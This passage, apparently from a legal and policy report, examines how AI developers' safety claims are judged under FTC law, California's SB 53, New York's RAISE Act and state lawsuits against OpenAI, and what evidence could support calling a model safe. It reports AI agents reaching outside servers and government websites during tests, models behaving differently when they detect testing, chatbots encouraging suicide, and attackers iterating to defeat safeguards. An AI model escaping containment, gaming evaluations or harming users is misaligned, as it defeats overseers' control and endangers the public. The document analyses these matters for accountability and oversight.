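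All four cases also concerned narrow products whose errors could be counted, for example by checking whether a program wrote a text or whether a visitor was carrying a knife. Even so, Pieces and Texas disagreed about the error rate for a single task. A general-purpose model performs thousands of tasks for people with different aims, some of whom will try to defeat its safeguards. No single accuracy figure could cover all these uses, and experts have not agreed on which failures should count or how rare they must be. A claim that such a model is safe is therefore much harder to prove or disprove than the claims in these cases.

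### What the settlements require

The settlements differ mainly in how closely they describe the evidence.

| Company | Evidence it needs for future performance claims | What it must record or disclose about that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Workado | Competent and reliable evidence, which must be scientific where experts would expect that | The source and make-up of the test data, how the company kept it separate from the training data, and why it suits the product's expected uses |
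| Evolv | Competent and reliable evidence, including for claims about testing | Whatever is necessary to show compliance, with no specific rules for test data |
| IntelliVision | Competent and reliable testing | Methods and results, the number of images and of different people in them, any alterations to the images, and any contrary information |
| Pieces | A defined measure and an explained method, or an assessment by an independent auditor | The definition and method, unless it chooses the auditor |

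The FTC's *Decision and Order* against Workado, which became final in August 2025, is the most useful model for AI. It addresses the two usual ways of getting a flattering result, which are testing a model on examples it has already seen and testing it on easier material than customers will submit. Workado must also have adequate, timely evidence each time it repeats a claim. Under the same terms, a developer could not keep quoting a test of last year's model after replacing it. The FTC's *Decision and Order* in the IntelliVision case, which the agency finalised in January 2025 according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025), is similarly specific. It requires a count of different people as well as of images, which makes it harder for the company to describe 100,000 faces as millions again.

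None of the FTC's orders sets a minimum score or requires an outside test. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the agency to require independent testing of Workado's detector. The FTC declined, saying that independent tests could count as evidence but that the order already protected consumers adequately. That position is reasonable in Workado's case, because the company's mistake was to borrow the wrong figure. In Evolv's case, an outside test was part of the problem, so requiring one would have achieved little without rules about who designs the test and who edits the report.

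The public may never see the evidence that Workado must now keep. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a duty to post a statement about the evidence on the company's website within a day of making a claim. The final order omits this duty, although its definitions still refer to a provision on a "Public Statement". Texas let Pieces choose between explaining its measure openly and hiring an auditor. Disclosure would help a hospital more than it would help a student using a text detector, because a hospital has staff who can assess a method.

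The sanctions were mild. Workado paid nothing, though it could owe up to $53,088 for each future violation, according to Crowell & Moring. The settlements also do little to expose other AI companies to penalties, because the FTC cannot use a settled order to put them on notice. It would first have to win a contested case about an AI claim, as it did with claims about biodegradable plastic in *ECM BioFilms*.

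### Industry review of Apple, Google and Microsoft

The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own complaints body, has examined AI claims by much larger companies. *AI Washing and the Law*, an article by Protzmann, one of the division's lawyers, describes three of its cases. Apple had advertised some Apple Intelligence features as "Available Now" before releasing them. Google's promotional material for Gemini implied a smooth, real-time performance that the model might not consistently deliver. Microsoft had based productivity claims for Copilot on users' perceptions, without objective data.

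None of these claims was about safety, but the same reasoning would apply to safety claims. A demonstration can exaggerate a model's abilities even if every statement in it is true, and an edited video of a model refusing dangerous requests could exaggerate its safeguards in the same way. The Microsoft case is the closest to the four settlements. Users' reports that they work faster are good evidence of how they feel about a product, but users may be wrong about their own output. A survey of users who feel safe would be even weaker evidence that a model is safe. Protzmann expects that some performance claims may now require benchmarks or outside evaluations.

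### Why the FTC abandoned Rytr

Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce unlimited customer reviews from a few words of instruction. In its 2024 complaint, the FTC said subscribers could use it to generate thousands of fake reviews. It alleged that offering the tool was unfair and gave customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people. Commissioners Ferguson and Holyoak voted against the case, objecting that the complaint described possible harm rather than actual injury, gave too little weight to the tool's benefits and did not allege that Rytr itself had misled anyone.

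The FTC's order against Rytr became final in December 2024 and banned the company from offering any AI service that generated reviews. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the agency to review its past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel those that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the FTC voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order, with the company's consent. This was the agency's first action under that part of the plan, according to Inside Privacy.

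The FTC concluded that Rytr's service had not violated Section 5, so the ban gave consumers no benefit. Reed Smith identifies three situations in which the FTC still considers a company liable for giving others the means to deceive: supplying sellers with deceptive marketing material, supplying an inherently deceptive product, and supplying a product to a customer the company knows, or has reason to know, will use it to break the law. A product with a legitimate use is not inherently deceptive just because some customers may abuse it.

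This decision narrows the FTC's power over what AI products can do but does not change the reasonable-basis rule. The agency said it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI, and its votes support that statement. All five commissioners, from both parties, approved the Evolv case, and an all-Republican Commission approved the Workado case. The final Workado order came a month after the AI Action Plan.

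A developer would therefore not break the law simply by selling a model that a fraudster could use to write convincing emails. If it advertised that the model refuses to help with fraud, it would need evidence for that claim. The FTC could not use the rule against a developer that sold the same model without making any express or implied claim about its safeguards.

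## Frontier developers' safety statements under consumer law and state statutes, 2023 to 2026

The companies in the FTC's settled AI cases sold products for a single task. Before bringing any of those cases, the agency had questioned OpenAI, which makes general-purpose models. In July 2023 *The Washington Post* published a 20-page demand in which the FTC sought OpenAI's public statements about its models' capabilities, accuracy and risks. The agency also requested any research on how well consumers understood "the accuracy or reliability of outputs", and asked how the company assessed safety before releasing a model.

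The FTC could build a deception case from such material, because it would show what OpenAI had told people, how they understood it and what the company knew at the time. No public complaint followed. Two states have since enacted statutes on what frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, may say about the dangers of their models.

### California's SB 53

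California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, must also publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it.

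A statement can violate SB 53 whatever its audience, whether it appears in a system card, a blog post or a letter to a regulator. The state does not have to show that a consumer saw it. In this respect SB 53 is broader than EU consumer law, which covers only what businesses tell consumers.

The statute's subject matter is much narrower. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as give expert-level help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would normally fall outside the statute, even if the chatbot harmed many teenagers in separate incidents.

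Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to owe it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that lied about catastrophic risk would break the rule but would not owe this penalty.

### Does the defence require evidence?

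SB 53 exempts a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was also "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that knew of contrary results could not rely on the defence just because its claim looked sensible to outsiders. The defence could also fail for an honest developer that had no good reason for its claim.

The table applies the FTC's rule and SB 53 to an invented claim, "our model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon". It assumes the claim appears in advertising and matters to buyers, because the FTC's rule would not apply otherwise.

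| Facts | FTC's reasonable-basis rule | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran no tests; the claim is true | Violation | Probably no violation |
| The developer ran no tests; nobody knows whether the claim is true | Violation | The state probably cannot prove its case |
| The developer ran no tests; the claim is false | Violation | Violation; the developer would struggle to show that the claim was reasonable |
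| Sound tests supported the claim; it later proves false | No violation when the developer made it | The defence probably applies |

Under SB 53, therefore, the reasonable-basis test applies only if a developer's statement is false or misleading. The developer's evidence then becomes central, and a court could judge it by several of the Pfizer factors, especially the harm a false claim would do and what experts consider adequate. The statute lists no factors and does not specify which side must prove the defence.

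California could try to close the gap in the first two rows by arguing that an untested claim is misleading even if true, as the FTC reasoned in its 1984 policy statement. Courts have not treated missing evidence as enough to make a claim misleading under California's general advertising law, although the argument would rely on a natural reading of "misleading".

The two approaches would also differ where the science is immature. If no existing test can show that a model is incapable of helping with a weapon, a developer that claims this should qualify or drop the claim under the FTC's rule. Under SB 53, it could argue that it used the best tests available and drew a reasonable conclusion from them. That argument is stronger for "we found no sign of this ability in our tests" than for "our model cannot do this".

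Other parts of SB 53 make such disputes easier to investigate. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. It can also face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework. A developer that promises a particular test in its framework and skips it could therefore be liable even if the model proves harmless.

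### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements, but only in or about the documents the act required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53, and the legislature passed those amendments in 2026.

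The amended act follows California's wording on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and includes the same defence for reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act does not apply until 1 January 2027.

Dropping "knowingly" brings New York closer to a substantiation rule. Under the original text, a developer that had never investigated a risk could say that it did not know its reassuring statement was false. The amended text would require it to defend the statement as reasonable, which is difficult without having investigated the risk. But a violation in New York, as in California, still requires a false or misleading statement.

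### Florida's suit against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it relied on older law. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) names OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. Its ten counts include deception, negligence, defective design, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and reliable while the chatbot encouraged suicide, helped people plan killings and gave dangerous advice.

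Several of the challenged statements are quite different kinds of claim.

| Statement | Where OpenAI or Altman made it | How easily evidence could support or refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | OpenAI's LinkedIn account | Fairly easily, once a court decides what "safe" and "helps" mean |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI's page on safety and alignment | With difficulty; it resembles general praise, though internal decisions could contradict it |
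| A "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Altman, promoting GPT-5 | Partly; a court might treat it as obvious exaggeration |
| ChatGPT can help run a 2,000-acre farm | OpenAI's "Generations of Farming" advertisements | Easily, for each task the advertisements show |

The statement about teenagers is the most important of these for safety claims. In the fraud count, Florida reads it as a claim that ChatGPT "is safe for teenagers", which is stronger than "helps keep teens safe". OpenAI could reply that a seat belt helps keep passengers safe without preventing every death. Florida could answer that parents notice "safe by default" and overlook "helps", as some tire buyers took "The Safe Tire" to mean that no tire would fail. A survey of parents would be good evidence of how they understand the statement.

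Florida does not allege in any of its ten counts that OpenAI broke the law by making claims without a reasonable basis. The closest allegation is that OpenAI falsely represented ChatGPT as going through adequate safety testing while "actively undermining safety in the pursuit of profit". Florida also alleges, as a separate unfair practice, that OpenAI offered a dangerous product without adequate testing, and that Altman pushed out GPT-4o without sufficient safety review. These allegations concern evidence, but Florida presents the wrongdoing as lying about testing and careless conduct.

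Florida could have added a substantiation claim. Its consumer statute requires courts to give "great weight" to the FTC's interpretations of deception, and the reasonable-basis rule is one of the oldest of these. The state would then have had to prove that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT kept teenagers safe and that the company's evidence was too weak to support that statement. It would not have had to prove that ChatGPT is unsafe.

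Florida may have had tactical reasons for alleging that OpenAI knew of the dangers. The allegations support both the fraud count and the penalty Florida seeks of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and they are more compelling to a jury than an argument about the quality of the company's tests. But the statute also treats a violation as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive, so a developer that advertised safety without checking might owe the same penalty.

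Some of Florida's evidence is weaker than its allegations. To show that ChatGPT is "shockingly unreliable", the state cites a study in which about 45% of chatbot answers about the news had errors. The study covered several companies' chatbots, and an error rate for news questions shows little about how ChatGPT answers questions about farming or responds to a suicidal teenager. The state is making a mistake similar to Workado's by applying a result for one kind of content to others.

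### From one state to many

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own state court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states coordinated the suits and share the same counsel, and that the complaints contain long identical passages. The eight complaints are therefore not independent assessments of the evidence, although the courts could reach different conclusions about it.

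The states challenge assurances about both the product and its testing. *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, presents deception about ChatGPT's safety as the main charge. Iowa's attorney general said OpenAI claims that ChatGPT is safe while it coaches people to commit suicide. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also allege OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, which is almost the same allegation as Florida's.

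Arkansas also accuses OpenAI of hiding what it knew, which goes beyond making claims without evidence. The state's attorney general, Tim Griffin, said OpenAI told people ChatGPT was safe but "knew ChatGPT had significant risks and limitations". Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* that the state is suing under its deceptive-practices statute and a law on children's online privacy. It seeks $10,000 per violation, and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person.

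Besides honest advertising, Arkansas wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work, and to ban models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values. This would require verification before research rather than before a claim. Even the strictest green-claims proposal let a company keep making a product while a verifier reviewed its claims about that product.

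Texas then sued OpenAI and Altman in October. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes the case as a consumer-protection suit over harmful advice and a product that is addictive to children. In November, California's attorney general, the only official who can seek penalties under SB 53, also sued OpenAI. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports accusations of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public. Deception and public nuisance claims predate SB 53 and do not depend on it.

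### OpenAI's response and the first ruling

According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI responded to the eight suits by saying it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders. It added that no system can be perfect and that states should adopt policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections.

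The new version may help OpenAI defend its current claims, but it cannot show that earlier claims were true. Fortune points out that the states' allegations may all concern events before August. The evidence about the new version is also disputed. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended. OpenAI's reply also makes a comparative safety claim, "industry-leading." If the company used that term in an advertisement and readers took it as a factual comparison, the FTC's rule would require evidence about rivals' safeguards as well as OpenAI's.

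In the only ruling so far in Florida's case, a federal judge returned it to state court in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). Florida had pleaded only state-law claims and expressly disclaimed federal ones. The decision helps states that want their own courts to interpret their consumer laws, but it does not settle whether OpenAI deceived anyone.

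On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Florida wants OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, to keep minors off the service, and to stop developing new models without independent safeguards. The motion is the latest event listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026).

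An order against "misrepresenting safety" would leave OpenAI to guess which statements it could still make. The order against Firestone was more useful because it named the prohibited phrases and required a disclosure beside any other safety claim. A court could similarly prohibit OpenAI from calling ChatGPT "safe by default" and require any narrower claim to name the protection and its known limits.

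### Rogue agents and the FTC's second investigation

Florida's motion relies partly on incidents unrelated to ChatGPT's conversations with users. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, gained access to servers at the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. Florida also cites an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported on 9 October that its models had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

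State officials also turned to consumer law over these incidents. On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general (2026) wrote to Altman that OpenAI had unleashed an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight". They demanded that OpenAI stop such tests until it could show it was able to conduct them responsibly. Later that month, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether the company had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

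Consumer law does not fit these incidents well. MLex (2026) reports that some observers see a possible mismatch because the incidents involved internal tests of products that were not on sale. Hugging Face lost control of its servers, but not because it relied on an advertising claim. A deception case would require a statement from OpenAI to consumers, such as an assurance that it tests dangerous models in isolation, and a reason why that statement mattered to people deciding whether to use ChatGPT. An unfairness case would not require a false statement, but the FTC would have to show that consumers suffered substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh.

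The FTC is now examining similar questions. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that on 30 September an agency official confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. They report that the investigation began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, so that incident cannot have prompted it.

The FTC sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, the same day as the eight state suits. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop*, citing a person familiar with the matter, that each demand is more than 50 pages long. The agency asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It also plans to compel top executives to testify. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson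 confirmed the demands to CBS News but declined to comment further, so the account of their contents rests on Curi's source.

The request for marketing materials is the most relevant to claim substantiation. With those and the internal records, the FTC could compare what a company told the public on a given date with what its staff knew at the time. It could find that a claim was false, lacked adequate evidence, or was sound. The agency has accused neither company of breaking the law, and its 2023 demand to OpenAI shows that such a request may not lead to a public case.

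Curi's source expects demands to outside AI organisations later, and METR is the one already named in the investigation. Its records could be valuable even if METR did nothing wrong, because a developer that advertises an outside evaluation may describe the result accurately but leave out how little time or access the evaluator had. An enforcer needs the correspondence behind a report as well as the report itself, as Evolv's "fully independent" test showed.

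If the FTC brought a case, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would have to reconcile it with his vote against the Rytr complaint, which he opposed partly because it described possible harm rather than actual injury. He now co-chairs a White House group on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, and has said that companies should not release unsafe systems, according to Curi. A case about false or unsupported safety claims would fit his record better than one about dangerous research, since he supported the charges against IntelliVision over its claim of "zero bias".

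### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

The FTC has also considered what users expect of an AI system's answers. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The agency published a proposed statement on AI accuracy in July 2026.

The legal theory depends on what consumers expect. If they expect a chatbot to answer as accurately as it can, a developer that deliberately makes its answers less accurate without telling them may be deceiving them. A state law that required such changes could then make it impossible for the developer to comply with both that law and the FTC Act, in which case federal law prevails.

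A developer could often avoid that choice by telling users about the change, because an accurate explanation may prevent deception. The theory is strongest against a state law that required inaccurate answers and prohibited the developer from telling users so. The FTC Act also has no clause that expressly overrides state consumer law, and courts do not have to adopt an agency's policy statement. The theory also needs evidence of what users expect. A consumer survey like the one behind the Green Guides would help, since people who ask a chatbot for a poem, a diagnosis or a political opinion may expect quite different things.

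SB 53 and the RAISE Act govern what developers publish about catastrophic risk and do not require models to change their answers, so this theory gives little reason to override the two laws' rules against false statements. The theory could even help states that sue developers. If users expect accurate answers, a company that advertises a chatbot for health or business advice may be implying that its answers are accurate, and the FTC's own rule would require it to have evidence for that claim. Florida already complains that OpenAI's advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

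## What evidence would support calling a model safe, tested or low-risk

If the FTC brings a case based on the documents it demanded in October 2026, it will have to decide how much evidence a developer should have held. The FTC has not decided this for a general-purpose model, but the Pfizer factors are a reasonable place to start.

### Three claims under the Pfizer factors

The table applies the factors to three invented claims about a general-purpose chatbot.

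| Factor | "Safe for teenagers" | "Independently tested for dangerous capabilities" | "Low risk of catastrophic misuse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | An objective claim about health and safety | A claim to hold a particular kind of proof, which may also imply that the model passed | A prediction about what other people will do with the model |
| Product | A chatbot that teenagers may use alone and for hours | A model whose abilities buyers cannot easily measure | A model open to millions of people, a few of whom want to do harm |
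| Harm if false | Suicide or self-harm, and parents who supervise less | Businesses and officials who skip their own checks | Many deaths, mostly of people who never saw the claim |
| Benefit if true | Parents can choose a safer product | Buyers can favour models that outsiders have checked | Governments and businesses can favour less dangerous models |
| Cost of evidence | Moderate for simulated conversations, higher for studies of real teenagers | Moderate | Very high, and nobody can stage a real attack as a test |
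| What experts consider reasonable | Clinicians have established methods for studying harm to adolescents | Evaluators have methods, but no common standard for a pass | Experts disagree about whether any current method is enough |

A claim that a model is "safe for teenagers" needs strict proof, because the possible harm is severe and much of the testing is affordable. Clinicians should help write the test conversations and judge the answers. Some conversations must be long, since a safeguard that works on a teenager's first message may fail by the hundredth. The developer also needs evidence that its age check works, because extra protections don't help a 14-year-old whom the system treats as an adult. The developer would also have to follow real users, since a simulated conversation cannot show whether a teenager became more isolated over six months.

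In September 2025 the FTC demanded information from companies that offer companion chatbots, including what they had told users and parents about intended audiences and negative effects, according to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026).

A developer that had only run simulations could still tell parents something useful: "In 5,000 simulated conversations about self-harm, this version gave a response our clinicians judged appropriate in 97%. We have not studied its effects on real teenagers." This wording is less attractive than "safe", but parents would learn from it that 3% of the responses were not judged appropriate.

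"Independently tested for dangerous capabilities" is an establishment claim, so the developer must have at least the proof it advertises. An outside body must have tested this model, or one so similar that the difference does not matter, and must have been free to choose its methods and write its conclusions. If readers also infer that the model passed, the Pfizer factors would help decide what other evidence the developer needs. If the evaluator found a dangerous ability, saying only "independently tested" would be true but misleading. After a short evaluation, a developer could say, "An outside team spent two weeks testing this version for help with cyberattacks. It did not test for help with biological weapons." The developer should also state the result.

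"Low risk of catastrophic misuse" is the hardest claim to support. The developer would have to say how much risk counts as low and estimate how many people might try to misuse the model. It would also need trials comparing what novices can do with and without the model, attacks on its safeguards by skilled people with plenty of time, and evidence that thieves could not steal the model and remove the safeguards. The cost of this work does not justify weaker evidence when so many lives are at stake. With current methods, a developer should probably drop the unqualified claim and could instead say: "In our trial, novices using this version planned no better than novices using the internet. The trial does not show what a skilled group could do."

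The expert-opinion factor is awkward for developers because of what they have told lawmakers. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, recall that in 2024 Anthropic's chief executive cited the "nascency" of AI evaluation as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. OpenAI had also called the field "nascent" in 2023, when urging the government to help it mature. Both statements may have described the science fairly, but if tests are too immature to support a detailed law, they are also a weak basis for an unqualified promise to customers.

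Yew and Judge also argue that evaluations can make the industry look like the natural technical authority on its own regulation. That is a problem for the same factor, what experts consider reasonable, because many leading experts on frontier models work for the companies that sell them. A court that relied only on those experts might approve whatever the companies already did.

### Ten thousand conversations without a failure

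Suppose a developer tests its chatbot in 10,000 conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials with no failures.

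At 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate of 0.03% would mean 30,000 failures daily. That is the upper bound. The true number might be zero, and the test result is consistent with either. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need about 300 million test conversations without a failure.

Even the 0.03% bound holds only if the trials are independent, they represent real use, and the people or programs checking them notice every failure. A developer that writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times has 10,000 conversations, but the model may handle every version of a scenario the same way. In the worst case, those conversations amount to only 100 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 3%.

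A representative sample can also hide danger to a small group. If one conversation in a thousand involves a teenager in crisis, 10,000 representative conversations will include about ten such conversations. Ten clean results are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26% for those teenagers. So a developer should run a separate, large test of these conversations and report its results separately. An average over all users is poor evidence about these teenagers, just as Firestone's test on one wet surface was poor evidence about other roads.

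### Attackers and rare disasters

Unlike a random user, an attacker keeps changing his request until something works, and he can automate the search. If each attempt had an independent 0.03% chance of success, 10,000 attempts would give him a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The test result that looked reassuring for ordinary conversations is therefore alarming if one person can make that many attempts.

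Attempts to break a model's safeguards are not independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal. An attacker who finds a method that works can publish it, and the failure rate among people who copy it may approach 100%. A sample of earlier conversations would not have predicted that rate. Evidence of resistance to attack should therefore include how skilled the attackers were, how long they worked, what access they had and whether they succeeded. For example, "Six specialists attacked this version for 200 hours and found two methods, which we have since blocked" is informative, although it gives no failure rate.

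Rare, severe harms cause a different difficulty. If a failure happens in one conversation in a billion, a service with 100 million conversations a day will have one about every ten days. The developer would need three billion trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher. A single failure rate also counts an insult and working instructions for a weapon equally, though one answer that led to an epidemic would be far worse than thirty thousand rude answers a day.

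Evaluators cannot directly test whether a model would help cause an epidemic, so they measure something that might contribute to one, such as whether the model helps a novice with laboratory work. The developer then has to argue from that measurement to the risk of an epidemic. A larger sample makes the measurement more precise but does not strengthen that argument.

### What benchmarks and system cards can support

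*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) draws on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the report's conclusion that such gaps "define the limits of what any current assessment can confidently claim".

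Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* quotes the report's finding that reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct". AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A good test result may therefore be as unrepresentative of real use as Volkswagen's emissions figures were.

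Despite these findings, a benchmark can still show that a model refused a fixed set of dangerous requests more often than its predecessor did, though not that the model is safer overall, because "safety" covers many unrelated problems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists deceptive content, offensive cyber capabilities and biased outputs among them. Ren, Basart and colleagues also warned in 2024 that a "safety" score may rise simply because a model has become more capable.

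A system card can report every score accurately and still not support its conclusion. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 62% of questions about laboratory problems correctly, and concludes that the model could not help a novice make a biological weapon. Readers would need to know how novices and specialists scored, what score would have worried the developer and whether it chose that threshold before seeing the result. They would also need to know how hard the testers tried. A model that fails a task on the first attempt may succeed with better instructions, a search tool and ten more attempts, all of which a determined user could supply.

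Outside reviewers have found large differences between developers. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic earned the highest overall grade and led five of six domains. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a range of outside testers. The reviewers gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades.

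Such grades are useful evidence about companies but weaker evidence about any particular model. A careful company may build a more dangerous model than a careless one because it is better at building models. Broad testing also may not justify the company's conclusion. If Anthropic advertised its first place as proof that its model was the safest to use, it would be claiming more than the index measured.

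A system card also comes at the end of a long development process. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) objected that testing before release does not catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. The incidents of 2026 showed that the objection was sound. A developer can truthfully claim that it "tests every model before release" without showing that its unreleased models are under control.

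### What an outside evaluator can add

Independent evaluators can correct for a developer's interest in a good result, but only as far as their access allows. An evaluator who can only send messages to a finished chatbot cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter, or see earlier test results that the developer chose not to publish. For that, she needs versions of the model without the safeguards, the developer's records and permission to question staff.

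OpenAI has begun to offer some evaluators closer access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols provide for a secure on-site environment and discussions with employees, and they cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. It is sensible to cover these subjects, given that Evolv had helped design its "fully independent" test and edit the report. The new arrangement should be judged by what the assessors publish, especially if they find something OpenAI would rather keep private.

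The time an evaluator has matters as much as her access. If she spends two weeks looking for a dangerous ability and finds none, a criminal with six months may still find one. She should therefore state in her report how long she worked, and a developer that quotes the report should include this information.

As with environmental seals, an ordinary fee threatens an evaluator's independence less than dependence on the company does. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to test the next model may hesitate to publish a harsh report on the current one, even if the developer pays it nothing. An evaluator with a small budget may have to skip expensive work, such as trials with hundreds of novices, and leave the developer to produce that evidence.

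Independent assessment of AI also lacks agreed professional standards. OpenAI has backed California bills on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. Until such standards exist, "independently tested" could describe anything from a week of asking the model casual questions to a year of work inside the company.

### Safety cases as an evidence file

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. It could supply the reasoning that a list of scores in a system card lacks. To support the claim that a public chatbot gives novices no material help with biological weapons, the developer might argue that the model knows too little, that filters block dangerous answers, or that monitors catch the people who get past the filters. Each argument would need its own tests. The case should also include contrary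 results, since the order in *POM Wonderful* required the company to consider the entire body of relevant evidence.

Several weak safeguards can add up to a strong one, but only if they fail for unrelated reasons, which the developer must prove. If a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and a monitor independently misses 10%, one dangerous request in a thousand gets past both. But if the disguise that gets a request past the filter also works on the monitor, as many as one in a hundred could get through.

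OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the materials for such an argument. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) lists four layers of protection: training the model to behave as its developers intend, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient.

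OpenAI says in the document that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm from models still in research, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It gives alignment more weight once a model is released to the public, alongside filters and investigations of misuse. This admission would be useful to an enforcer if OpenAI ever advertised a model as safe simply because it was aligned.

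The document also shows why a claim should match what its supporting figure measures. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of someone giving the order. When a research agent reached the internet in September, monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, yet OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. The 35-second figure supports a claim about how fast the switch works, but a claim about how fast OpenAI stops a misbehaving model would also need evidence about how quickly people respond.

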